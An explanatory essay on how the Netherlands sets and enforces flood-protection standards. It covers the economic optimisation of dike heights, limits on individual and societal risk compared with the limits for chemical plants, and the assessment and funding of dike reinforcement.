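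Van Dantzig knew that V would not stay constant, because he expected wealth to grow by about 2% a year. He subtracted this growth from the discount rate, which halves P*. In his most pessimistic case, he also assumed that the dikes would sink by a metre per century relative to the sea and that engineers would restore the lost height every 75 years. The full model then gave a dike height of 6.73 metres and a flood probability of roughly 1 in 150,000 just after the dikes were raised.

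Eijgenraam (2006), an economist at the government's economic forecasting bureau, called this solution "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. It is incomplete because it does not determine when to reinforce a dike, though this hardly mattered in 1953, when the work was obviously urgent. The error is in how it treats economic growth. In van Dantzig's plan, the first reinforcement allows for all future growth, and later ones only make up for sinking. Each later reinforcement returns the dike to the same flood probability, although a flood would by then destroy several times as much. Applying van Dantzig's formula afresh at the second reinforcement would give a higher dike than his plan provided for.

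Eijgenraam's solution controls the expected yearly loss, S = PV, instead of the probability alone. If wealth grows at a rate γ and the water rises by η per year relative to the land, S grows at the rate γ + αη. Reinforcement brings it down again. Because part of the cost is the same for a small job as for a large one, it pays to build rarely and in big steps. The right moment comes when

S before the work − S after the work = δ × total cost of the work

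which means that the reduction in expected loss in the first year just covers a year's interest. The size of the step follows from a second condition, which balances the cost of extra height against the smaller losses and the longer wait until the next job.

Eijgenraam applied this to van Dantzig's data, adding a fixed cost of 62 million guilders from the Delta Committee's final report. The dikes should have gone up by 2.36 metres at once and then by another 1.29 metres every 73 years. Each later reinforcement costs about 116 million guilders, or 4.6 million a year in interest. The reinforcement becomes worthwhile when the expected loss reaches about 4.8 million a year, because it reduces that loss to less than 0.2 million.

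The flood probability rises between reinforcements and drops at each one. It starts at 1 in 120,000 and climbs to about 1 in 18,000 over 73 years as the water rises. Meanwhile the wealth behind the dike more than quadruples, so the second reinforcement has to bring the probability down to around 1 in 520,000. When potential damage keeps growing, a reinforcement's lifetime benefits exceed its costs long before the best time to build it, so this ordinary test of a public project is a poor guide to timing. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* (Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) later gave an explicit formula for the repeating pattern and proved that no other schedule costs less.

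Van Dantzig's pessimistic case turned out to be about right, but by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. The Dutch economy grew by roughly 3.8% a year over the following half-century, nearly twice his figure, while the sea at Hook of Holland rose by only about 22 centimetres per century. With the actual rates, the expected loss grows by 4.4% a year instead of 4.6%, and the middle of the optimal range for 1953 is about 1 in 14,000. Eijgenraam concluded that the legal standard of 1 in 10,000 for central Holland looked too weak.

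The discount rate remained the most contestable input. Van Dantzig doubted that any market rate suited an investment lasting centuries, and found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment. In Eijgenraam's model, the average optimal flood probability is almost proportional to the discount rate, so increasing the rate from 4% to 7% raises the probability from 1 in 3,500 to 1 in 2,000. Repeated reinforcement partly addresses the concern about later generations, because people in 2150 will not depend on a dike height chosen today, and the planned probabilities become stricter as wealth grows. But within the life of a single reinforcement, discounting still counts later victims for less. At 5.5%, the rate the government prescribed when it reviewed the standards, a loss avoided in 40 years counts 12% as much as the same loss avoided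 now.

### Which areas deserved stricter standards

The review extended this method to the whole country, and *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) reported the results. Deltares, a Dutch water research institute where Kind worked, used more than 600 simulated floods to estimate the water depth, damage and number of deaths in each area. The estimated probability that existing dikes would fail was on average two to five times higher than the legal standards suggested, partly because earlier studies had underestimated water seeping underneath. A computer model then searched for the series of reinforcements with the lowest total cost over 300 years.

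A sawtooth has no single value to write into law. Kind therefore used Eijgenraam's middle probability, which lies between the value just after a reinforcement and the highest tolerable value just before the next one. A dike passes this middle value about 20 years before it reaches the highest tolerable one, which is about how long it takes to plan and build a large reinforcement. The middle probability was thus meant as a signal to start preparing, the purpose the alert value now serves. Kind calculated the optimum for 2050 because it becomes stricter every year and the government wanted standards that would last.

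| Area | Old standard (exceedance) | Total loss in 2050 (€ billion) | Cost of making floods ten times rarer (€ million) | Optimal flood probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelderse Vallei, Rhine side | 1 in 1,250 | 58.2 | 14 | 1 in 159,600 |
| South Holland, near Rotterdam | 1 in 10,000 | 75.1 | 348 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Zutphen | 1 in 1,250 | 6.6 | 35 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Betuwe | 1 in 1,250 | 70.8 | 850 | 1 in 2,700 |
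| Zuid-Beveland, west | 1 in 4,000 | 6.0 | 325 | 1 in 700 |
| Texel | 1 in 4,000 | 1.3 | 118 | 1 in 300 |

The first row is the valley behind the Grebbedijk. Its optimum is so strict because a short, cheap dike protects a very large area. The dike later received an alert value of 1 in 100,000, which is not far from that optimum. A flood would do more damage in the Betuwe, between two branches of the Rhine, but long dikes surround it and every improvement is expensive.

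Although the model is elaborate, its results stay close to van Dantzig's formula. Making floods ten times rarer requires raising the dike by ln(10)/α metres, which costs about 2.3k/α. Substituting this cost into the formula for P*, with a discount rate of 5.5%, gives an optimal return period of 42 times the ratio of the loss to the cost of that tenfold reduction. Kind found a factor of 38 across 73 areas and parts of areas.

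The standards along the Rhine and Meuse had been too weak. Most areas between the rivers needed a standard of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 1,250, because a flood there could be 4 to 5 metres deep. Standards in the north and southwest seemed stricter than the costs and benefits justified. Along the Wadden Sea, the optimum was around 1 in 500, compared with legal standards of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. The comparison is rough because the old numbers were exceedance probabilities and the new ones are flood probabilities. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* that two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements would go to the three regions that most needed them.

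### The inputs and their price on life

The cost-benefit analysis behind the 2017 standards used these main parameters:

| Parameter | Value | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 5.5% per year | Weaker standards |
| Value of preventing one death | €6.7 million | Stricter standards |
| Growth in potential loss | 1.9% per year | Stricter standards |
| Reference year | 2050 | Stricter standards |

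The growth rate follows from Kind's loss estimates, which roughly double between 2011 and 2050 in almost every area. Kind also counted €100,000 for each serious injury and €2,500 for the distress of each evacuated person.

The value of preventing a death, which Kind rounds to €7 million, comes from a survey in which households chose between options with different costs and flood risks. If people would each pay €60 a year to reduce their yearly risk of drowning from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, dividing €60 by the reduction in risk gives about €6.7 million. The figure thus measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives. It is hard to reconcile with the rest of Dutch policy because, as Bos and Zwaneveld point out, it is three times the value the government uses for road safety.

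This inconsistency has a limited effect on average, because deaths, injuries and distress make up about 30% of the total loss. Applying the road-safety value would reduce V by a fifth at most and raise the optimal probability by about a quarter. The effect is greater near Rotterdam, where deaths account for more than half of the loss.

Another objection, which some members of the Delta Committee had already raised, is that the method protects wealth more than people. It values every death equally, but V also includes property, so an area with expensive buildings gets a stricter standard than a poorer one with the same population and the same dikes. Differences in the cost of dikes can produce even larger inequalities. By Kind's figures, a flood would kill 179 people in the western part of Zuid-Beveland and 33 in Zutphen. Yet the optimal standard for Zuid-Beveland is twelve times weaker, because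 making floods ten times rarer there costs nine times as much as in Zutphen. Under those standards, the average affected resident's yearly chance of drowning would be about 1 in 55,000 in Zuid-Beveland and 1 in 9 million in Zutphen. This is efficient, because moving money from Zutphen's dikes to Zuid-Beveland's would increase the country's total losses. Residents of Zuid-Beveland could reasonably reject that justification, and cost-benefit analysis can't resolve their objection. Dutch law deals with such cases through a separate limit on each person's risk.

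Kind tested how much the uncertain inputs matter by drawing them at random 10,000 times. For an area with an optimal flood probability of 1 in 2,000, the 80% confidence interval ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The largest source of uncertainty was the flood loss in 2050, which combines guesses about growth, the course of a flood, evacuation and prices. The ranking of the areas changed little, so the analysis is better evidence for relative standards, such as a much stricter one for the Grebbedijk than for Texel's dikes, than for any exact number.

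### Risk aversion and sea-level rise

Multiplying a loss by its probability treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €10 billion the same as a certain loss of €1 million. Van Dantzig had doubts about this, because a country does not face enough comparable disasters for the losses to average out. Most households would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance.

Kind added only 8% to material damage for risk aversion, assuming that a flood costs a household half of its consumption and that the state then compensates three-quarters of the loss. With the same method, the addition would be 41% if the state paid half and about 370% if it paid nothing. No Dutch law obliges the government to pay a set share, so the standards depend partly on compensation that the state has not promised. In the original report, Kind asked the government to accept responsibility for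 this compensation if it adopted the results.

In a Delft master's thesis, *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, Prevaes (2023) tried to measure people's attitudes to flood risk directly by giving them a series of choices about floods and money. The respondents felt losses about 1.5 times as strongly as equal gains and treated small probabilities as larger than they were. Their answers implied a value of €11.8 million per death prevented. When Prevaes recalculated the standards with these preferences, the optimal flood probabilities generally fell by a factor of about ten, at an extra cost of €37 per resident per year.

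Most of that tightening comes from people exaggerating small probabilities, which makes it a weak basis for policy. Prevaes also found that people hardly distinguish between probabilities below 1 in 100, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. This looks more like difficulty in understanding small numbers than a considered wish for safety, and people who cannot tell those probabilities apart would not notice the tenfold improvement they were paying for. The stronger aversion to losses is easier to defend as a preference, but it accounts for less of the tightening.

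Risk also enters through the discount rate, where it has the opposite effect. The Dutch government adds a premium to the rate for risky projects, which weakens flood standards, and Prevaes considers this a contradiction. The premium can be defended with Eijgenraam's reasoning that flood damage grows with the economy, so a dike saves most in futures where the country is rich and can best afford a loss. The premium reflects that link with economic growth, whereas Kind's 8% reflects households' fear of ruin.

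Van Dantzig, Eijgenraam and Kind all assumed a fixed rate of sea-level rise. In *Sea Level Rise and Optimal Flood Protection under Uncertainty* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer let both sea level and the economy vary at random. They kept van Dantzig's exponential relation between height and probability and fitted the model to Dutch data and the national weather institute's projections. If all dikes exactly met the 2017 standards, the chance of a flood somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 76 per year. They found that the optimal long-run chance is 1 in 194 with no further sea-level rise, 1 in 242 with moderate warming and 1 in 378 with severe warming, and concluded that the 2017 standards are not strict enough.

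Much of the difference may come from discounting. Prins and colleagues matched the government's more recent rate of 2.25%, which combines a risk-free rate of −1% with a premium of 3.25%. In van Dantzig's formula, lowering the rate from 5.5% to 2.25% divides the optimal probability by 2.4, about the same as the change from 1 in 76 to 1 in 194. Other results also agree with the formula. Doubling the cost of dikes roughly doubles the optimal probability. Doubling the initial chance of flooding has little effect on it in the long run, which fits the formula because P* does not depend on the starting height.

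Uncertainty about sea level always justified more protection, but only slightly more. Under moderate warming, it increased the optimal rise in dike height by 2100 from 72 to 73 centimetres. An adaptable programme can respond as the sea rises, so planners need not build for the worst case at the start. However, Prins and colleagues treated the probabilities of different sea levels as known and left out the scenarios in which Antarctic ice cliffs collapse and the sea rises much faster.

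## Limits on deaths in Dutch flood and industrial safety

The yearly chance of dying in a flood may not exceed 1 in 100,000 for anyone behind the dikes. This limit is separate from cost-benefit analysis and overrides it in places like western Zuid-Beveland, where the extra dike costs more than the damage it prevents. TU Delft calculates that a lifetime at exactly that risk shortens life expectancy by about 11 days.

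### The limit for each resident

The limit applies to local individual risk, the yearly chance that a person at a given place dies in a flood. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection calculates it as

Local individual risk = flood probability × mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction)

Mortality is the share of the people present who die when the area floods. It depends mainly on how deep the water gets and how fast it rises. In past floods it was around 1%, but it can reach 10% in a small, deep polder (low-lying land with dikes around it) that fills quickly after a breach. The evacuation fraction is the share of residents who get out before the water arrives, averaged over several scenarios that always include a flood without warning. It is lowest in the crowded areas near the coast.

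To turn the limit into a requirement for a dike, engineers set the left side to 1 in 100,000 and solve for the flood probability:

Highest flood probability = (1/100,000) / (mortality × (1 − evacuation fraction))

In a small, deep polder where nobody gets out in time and a flood kills 10% of the residents, the highest allowed chance of flooding is (1/100,000) / 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 per year. If 90% of the residents leave in time, a flood kills only 1% of them, and the allowed chance rises to 1 in 1,000 per year.

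| Area | Mortality | Nobody evacuated | 90% evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, deep polder | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large, deep polder | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Shallow polder | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

Engineers calculate mortality separately for each neighbourhood, defined by postcode, and the most dangerous neighbourhood determines the requirement for the whole dike segment. They also allow for neighbourhoods that can flood from more than one side. If two segments each have a flood probability of 1 in 1,000, a neighbourhood exposed to both has up to a 1 in 500 chance of flooding, so both segments need a stricter standard.

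The guarantee is weaker for people who cannot evacuate, because the evacuation fraction describes the average resident. In a large polder where 90% of people get out and the dike has a flood probability of 1 in 100, a bedridden patient whom nobody can move faces a yearly chance of death of 1/100 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft doctoral thesis on industrial and flood risks, preferred to leave evacuation out when judging dikes, because worse traffic congestion would otherwise raise the calculated risk and could force a water board into costly reinforcement. But leaving evacuation out would ignore the difference between a river flood that forecasters see coming and a sudden breach on the coast.

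### Many deaths at once

A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people may die together. TU Delft gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. These cars would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year if 1,000 people owned one and 100 deaths a year if 10 million did, although each owner's risk would be the same. Floods raise a further concern because the deaths would come in a single event. Societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

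Engineers display societal risk in an FN curve, a graph of the yearly probability of N or more deaths against N. They list the possible floods, sort them by number of deaths and add up the probabilities, starting with the deadliest. Suppose an area has three possible floods:

| Deaths | Yearly probability of this flood | Yearly probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 900 |
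| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The FN curve plots the last column against the first, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. It never rises from left to right, because a flood that kills 5,000 people also counts as one that kills at least 200.

Just before the new standards took effect, the Expertise Network put the probability of a flood killing 1,000 or more people in the Netherlands at about 1 in 5,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such flood in a 70-year lifetime is 1.4%. Once all flood defences meet the standards, the probability of a flood killing 10,000 or more people should be about 1 in 100,000 per year.

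The network judged whether the societal risk was acceptable by comparing the national curve with guide values from its predecessor, a technical advisory committee. The guide values allow more risk where people choose it or benefit from it. The curve fell within their range, and the network concluded that the individual limit and the cost-benefit analysis together kept societal risk low enough.

That conclusion depends heavily on how voluntary one considers life behind a dike. In TU Delft's account of the committee's method, an activity passes at the national level if

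expected deaths per year + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

where β is a "policy factor" for voluntariness and benefit. The standard deviation makes rare disasters weigh more than frequent small accidents with the same average toll. TU Delft suggests a β of 0.1 for floods, which makes the limit 10. But a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths has a standard deviation of about 32, so the left side comes to at least 95. Floods would pass only with a β of about 1, the value TU Delft assigns to driving a car.

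### From several tests to one standard

For most segments, the standard follows from the stricter of two flood probabilities: the one that satisfies the individual limit and the one that minimises total costs. The individual limit is stricter for about a third of the segments.

The limit on individual risk can require a stricter flood standard than the economic optimum, as in western Zuid-Beveland. The economic optimum there was a flood probability of 1 in 700, which left the average affected resident with a 1 in 55,000 risk of death. Reducing that risk to 1 in 100,000 would take a flood probability of about 1 in 1,300, and the most dangerous neighbourhood would need a lower one still. At the Grebbedijk, the economic optimum is the stricter of the two. It was close to 1 in 160,000 for the valley behind the dike, whereas the individual limit would require only about 1 in 10,000, even with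 a mortality of 10% and no evacuation.

Societal risk then led to stricter standards for six segments where a flood could kill a particularly large number of people. All six are in the southwest, where the large rivers meet the sea. Two protect the Alblasserwaard, and the others protect Rozenburg, eastern Voorne-Putten, the north of the island of Dordrecht, and South Holland near Rotterdam and Capelle.

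The government could have given societal risk a much larger role. A TU Delft textbook describes a procedure in which societal risk is a third criterion and the strictest of the three always applies. In its example, the probability of n or more deaths in one dike ring may not exceed 0.11/n². For a flood that kills 1,000 people, that is about 1 in 9 million per year, far stricter than any limit in Dutch law. The government avoided such strict limits by using societal risk as a national check, with adjustments in six places. As a result, the economic optimum still sets the standard in many places where a flood could kill hundreds.

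The last step was a political decision in which, according to the Expertise Network, the government considered how uncertain the inputs were and in many cases adopted the calculated results. The alert value follows the economic optimum. A dike that still meets its legal limit gives everyone behind it the guaranteed level of protection.

### Limits for hazardous plants

The Netherlands also limits deaths from accidents at chemical plants, fuel stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and other sites with dangerous substances. In 2000, a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede and killed 22 people. Four years later, a decree made legally binding a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per year on an individual's risk of death, ten times stricter than the limit for floods.

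That limit is still binding, and since 2024 it has been in article 5.7 of the Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving, the decree that also lists the flood probabilities for dikes. In IPLO's published text, municipalities must observe it when deciding where to allow vulnerable buildings, such as homes, schools and hospitals. They may accept 1 in 100,000 for some of these buildings for up to three years. For less vulnerable buildings, 1 in 1,000,000 is usually a "standard value". According to the explanatory note to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), a draft amendment, authorities may depart from a standard value if they give reasons, but not from a limit value.

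The gap between the flood and plant limits can be larger than the tenfold difference between their numbers. The plant limit is calculated for a hypothetical person who stands unprotected at the same spot all year, whereas the flood limit takes evacuation into account. In a polder where 90% of people get out, someone who always stays behind may face a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the plant limit. The gap can also be smaller, because the plant limit applies to each activity separately, while the flood limit covers the combined risk from every segment through which water could reach a home. A family living near several plants may therefore face a total risk above 1 in 1,000,000.

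For accidents with many deaths, Dutch policy long used an FN guide value. At any one site, the yearly probability of n or more deaths was not supposed to exceed 0.001/n².

| Deaths in one accident | Guide value per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a billion |

Because of the square, an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times rarer to stay below the line. A line proportional to 1/n, which engineers call risk-neutral, would have required it to be only ten times rarer. The guide value was never a hard limit, and authorities had to justify the risk they accepted whether it was above or below the line.

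TU Delft's textbook still presents this line as the Dutch criterion, but the national rules no longer include it. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from NIPV, the national institute for public safety, explains that "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds replaced it. Inside such an area, a municipality must take into account the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but the decree sets no maximum for that chance. A municipality complies if it keeps vulnerable buildings out of the area, ensures that people in those buildings are protected, or limits how many people are in the area and for how long.

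The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat defends the change by arguing that the old method used complex calculations to produce an abstract curve. Some useful measures, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard, did not affect the curve. This criticism is fair, but without a number, residents will find it harder to show that a municipality has accepted too much risk. At least one province wanted to keep a number. According to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Overzicht verschillen huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*, the province's new rules set the guide value themselves, whereas the earlier ones referred to national legislation.

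The line also had a logical flaw, which Jongejan shows with an example. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100, and an authority considers this just acceptable. If the authority weighs each accident by the square of the deaths, the two contribute equally, since 0.01 × 10² and 0.0001 × 100² both equal 1. If the operator then eliminates the larger accident, the authority should accept a doubling of the smaller one's probability to 1 in 50. Under an FN line drawn through the original curve, this would be unacceptable, because the probability of ten or more deaths could not exceed its old value of just over 1 in 100. The line limits each size of accident separately, so an improvement at one size does not offset a higher risk at another. A company could also split a large site into smaller legal entities,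 each with its own full allowance. Jongejan concludes that FN lines are useful as rough practical tools but do not follow from a consistent theory of how bad accidents are.

### Why plants face stricter limits than dikes

The guide value for 1,000 deaths at a plant was 1 in a billion per year, while the estimate for floods was 1 in 5,000. These figures differ mostly because the first is for a single plant and the second is for the whole country. But even a thousand plants, each exactly at the guide value, would have a combined probability of about 1 in a million per year, 200 times lower than the estimate for floods. Jongejan, comparing national estimates from 2001, also found that societal risk was high for floods compared with industry.

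One reason is that the state has a different role in each case. A plant's owner profits from an activity that endangers the neighbours, as an AI company might by releasing a dangerous model, and the government steps in to restrain the owner. Nobody imposes the sea on the residents of a polder. There the government supplies protection, which residents pay for through taxes and which no household could sensibly buy alone. TU Delft's policy factor expresses a similar idea in numbers. It starts from a young man's risk of dying in traffic, 1 in 10,000 per year, and multiplies it by β:

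| Activity | Voluntary? | Benefit to the person at risk | β | Individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Neutral | Direct | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Living behind a dike | No | Some | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Living near a factory or LPG station | No | None | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The model reproduces both Dutch limits, but this is weak support for them because the model assumes that accident statistics show what society has decided to accept. Jongejan calls this inference from what is to what ought to be controversial. He also doubts that voluntariness is the right measure. A poor man may drive an unsafe old car because he has no other way to get to work. His choice is hardly voluntary, yet the lack of an alternative makes him more willing to accept the risk. Jongejan would rather consider the available alternatives and the cost of reducing the risk.

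The limits for plants are also partly accidents of history. Jongejan cites research that traces 1 in 1,000,000 to a cancer study that needed a figure for "negligible risk" and proposed 1 in 10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency settled on 1 in a million instead, and that number spread from American regulations to other countries. The FN line began as a rule for LPG stations. According to a former senior official, the government extended it to hazardous sites of every kind and size because politicians could not defend a weaker line for anyone else. Schiphol airport exceeded the line and received an exemption because compliance would have cost too much. Officials did weigh costs and benefits when they first set the Dutch criteria, so the numbers were not wholly arbitrary.

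Jongejan judges safety limits by whether they direct money to where it prevents the most harm. If preventing a death costs more at a dike than at a plant, the country should accept a higher risk from floods, because equal limits would save fewer lives for the same money. By the same reasoning, he considers a single FN line for every plant a mistake, since a refinery and a filling station face very different costs. He argues that people who demand a uniform line confuse fairness with efficiency. His reasoning can justify a gap between the limits for floods and plants, but whether the actual gap is the right size depends on how the costs compare.

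The two systems value deaths differently, and costs do not explain why. The FN line for plants gave extra weight to large accidents, while the cost-benefit analysis for dikes counts each death equally. In Jongejan's example, if one death is valued at €1 million, a hundred deaths in one flood are valued at €100 million. Under a rule that squares the number of deaths, as the slope of the plant line suggests, they would be valued at €10 billion, and deaths would dominate the calculation for dikes. If the public dreads disasters more than the same number of separate deaths, it is hard to see why that should matter for an explosion and not for a flood.

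Cost is also a weaker argument for the tenfold gap between the individual limits, because those limits are meant to keep any one person from bearing a disproportionate share of the risk. A resident of a deep polder could fairly ask why they may be exposed to ten times the risk allowed for someone next to a chemical plant. The most practical answer is that people can be kept at a distance from plants. A council can refuse to allow houses beside one, and the state can pay an owner to move, as when it gave the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65 million to relocate its chlorine production and end regular chlorine transport by rail. About 60% of the Netherlands can flood, so keeping people away from the water is rarely an option.

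## Checking and enforcing the dike standards

Engineers have to calculate a dike's flood probability because, unlike its height, it can't be measured. To find out whether the Grebbedijk meets its limit of 1 in 30,000 per year, the water board also needs requirements it can check at a particular spot, such as how wide the dike must be given the sand underneath it.

### From the legal limit to one cross-section

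The calculation compares the load on the dike from the water level and waves with the dike's strength, which depends on its height, width and materials and on the ground below. The dike fails when the load exceeds the strength. Engineers know neither exactly, so they draw a fragility curve, which shows the chance of failure at each water level and rises towards 100% as the water gets higher. The formula for the flood probability uses these chances of failure.

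Behind a storm surge barrier, the load on a dike depends on whether the barrier closes properly as well as on natural conditions. In the Delft master's thesis *Safety standards for storm surge barriers*, De Bruijn (2025) shows that accounting for an imperfect barrier in the Eastern Scheldt raises the expected water levels behind it, and that the rarest levels rise most.

River dikes mostly fail in three ways, all of which threaten the Grebbedijk: waves overtop the crest, the inner slope slides, or piping undermines the dike. In piping, water seeps through a sand layer under the dike and carries grains out on the land side, forming a small channel that grows back towards the river.

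Any of these can flood the valley, so their probabilities together must stay within the legal limit. Dutch guidance divides the limit among them. By default, overtopping and piping each get 24%, damage to the outer revetment gets 10%, locks and other structures get 8%, sliding gets 4%, and everything else gets the remaining 30%. A water board may choose a different split, for instance if a dike contains no structures.

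Engineers then correct for the length effect, which arises because the soil varies from place to place. The guidance treats the dike as a row of stretches that fail independently and divides the permitted probability by

N = 1 + aL/b

where L is the length of the dike, a is the fraction of it that is sensitive to the mechanism, and b is the length of one independent stretch. For piping along the upper rivers, the default values are 0.9 for a and 300 metres for b. The Grebbedijk is 5.5 kilometres long, which gives a factor of 17.5. Overtopping needs little correction, because the whole dike faces the same high water and engineers know the crest height well.

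With these default values, the Grebbedijk's limit leads to the following requirements:

| Mechanism | Share of the limit | Permitted for the whole dike, per year | Length factor | Permitted at one cross-section, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopping | 24% | 1 in 125,000 | about 1 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Piping | 24% | 1 in 125,000 | 17.5 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Sliding of the inner slope | 4% | 1 in 750,000 | 4.6 | 1 in 3.5 million |

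If the dike were twice as long and had the same limit, the factor for piping would be 34, and the requirement for each cross-section would be about 1 in 4.3 million.

No field test can confirm a probability of 1 in 2.2 million, so engineers convert it into a safety factor. They take the river level with a 1 in 30,000 chance per year of being exceeded and calculate how far it stands above the water behind the dike. With the Grebbedijk's numbers, the dike must withstand about 1.15 times that difference without piping, so if the difference were 4 metres, it would have to withstand 4.6 metres. Whether it can depends on things a field crew can measure, such as the width of the dike's base, the thickness of the sand layer and the size of the grains. If the dike falls short, the board can widen it on the land side, so the water has further to seep, or put a screen in the ground.

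*Implementing risk based flood defence standards* (Slomp, 2016), a Rijkswaterstaat report, describes an assessment that starts with simple decision rules, moves to safety factors as a shortcut, and ends with a full probability calculation. Slomp expected the formal result to rest mainly on the full calculation. But according to Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023), the software used in the first assessment under the new standards could not yet produce precise flood probabilities, so managers placed each segment in a category according to its rough distance from the standard. The Netherlands therefore had a legal limit on flood probability for at least six years before its engineers could calculate that probability precisely.

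### How two legal values buy time

Once a segment's flood probability passes the alert value, its manager can apply for a reinforcement subsidy. According to Lanz's *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands*, the subsidy covers 90% of the cost. The work should be finished before the probability reaches the legal limit.

Suppose a water board has just rebuilt a dike with the same two values as the Grebbedijk. The new dike's flood probability is 1 in 120,000 and rises by 2.6% a year, the rate implied by Eijgenraam's calculation for central Holland.

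| Years after completion | Flood probability per year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 120,000 | The board completes the dike |
| 7 | 1 in 100,000 | The dike reaches its alert value and the board starts preparing |
| 27 | 1 in 59,000 | The board completes a reinforcement that took 20 years |
| 53 | 1 in 30,000 | Without the reinforcement, the dike would have reached its legal limit |

Here the board has 46 years between the alert value and the legal limit. If the probability rose twice as fast, the board would have 23 years, barely enough for a large project. But a dike has this warning period only if it starts out on the safe side of its alert value. The Grebbedijk met neither value when the new law took effect, so it had no warning period. At the end of 2022, about 10% of segments were between their two values, and 62% had already passed the legal limit. For some segments the two values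 are equal, which also leaves no warning period.

### Who assesses and who pays

Twenty-one water boards and Rijkswaterstaat manage the main flood defences. Rijkswaterstaat's share includes all six storm surge barriers. Each manager assesses its own defences at least once every twelve years. It also writes a yearly safety report, according to *Bouwwerk hoogwaterbescherming toelichting bij de platen* by the Expertise Network for Flood Protection (ENW). The minister prescribes the assessment method in the *Regeling veiligheid primaire waterkeringen 2023* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023).

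The inspectorate, which has supervised the assessments since 2013, checks whether the manager followed the rules and then issues a declaration of conformity. A water board needs this declaration to get reinforcement money from the Flood Protection Programme, which the boards and the state run together. The minister must review the standards themselves every twelve years to see whether the assumptions behind them, such as those about economic growth and evacuation, still hold.

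The state and the water boards each pay half of the programme through a joint account. The state alone pays for Rijkswaterstaat's own defences, under a different programme. A board is also supposed to contribute 10% of the cost of its own projects, but by 2024 the contribution had fallen to almost zero, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Resultaten evaluatie Waterwet, subsidieregeling HWBP en herijking HWBP* (2025), a letter to parliament. The programme sets the subsidy in advance from a cost estimate and does not adjust it to the actual cost afterwards. Because the boards bear the risk of overruns, they include generous reserves in their estimates, and if the work costs less than estimated, the subsidy can cover nearly all of it. The boards have since agreed to spend the unused contributions on their own reinforcement projects.

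Managers assess their own dikes, and the subsidy gives them a reason to be strict. A board can get money to strengthen a dike only if the dike fails its assessment, and most of that money comes from the state and the other boards. This makes hidden weaknesses less likely, but it probably also makes the programme more expensive. The inspectorate can only partly prevent the extra expense, because its declaration confirms that a manager followed the rules, and a manager can follow them while making very cautious assumptions about the soil.

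### The first assessment and the road to 2050

Managers finished assessing all 237 segments by the end of 2022. The inspectorate reported these results:

| Category | Position relative to the two legal values | Share of segments |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Meets both by a wide margin | 3% |
| A | Meets both | 25% |
| B | Meets the legal limit but not the alert value | 10% |
| C | Misses both | 36% |
| D | Misses both by a wide margin | 26% |

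So 38% of the segments met the legal limit and 62% did not. This sounds worse than it is, because the weakest point or a combination of weak points determines the verdict for a whole segment, and one faulty lock can make many kilometres of sound dike fail. The standards also assume the population, economy and climate of 2050, the year by which every segment must comply. In addition, 49 of the verdicts were provisional, although a manager could give a provisional verdict only after showing that the segment did not belong in category D.

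A verdict on a whole segment may not show which part fell short. The segments that contain the Maeslantkering near Rotterdam and the Ramspol barrier both missed their legal limits because of the dikes next to the barriers. All six storm surge barriers met the additional requirement on how often they may fail to close.

Estimates of how much dike needs reinforcing have changed considerably:

| Year of estimate | Length to reinforce | Cost to 2050 |
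|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 1,500 km | €8.5–13.8 billion |
| 2023 | nearly 2,000 km | €15.7–32.9 billion |
| 2025 | about 1,400 km | €14–23 billion |

The first two rows come from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023) and the third from the 2025 letter. The amounts use different years' prices, so part of the increase since 2014 is inflation. The 2023 range has only a 70% probability of containing the true cost. The length fell in 2025 largely because analysts counted only the parts of each failing segment that need work.

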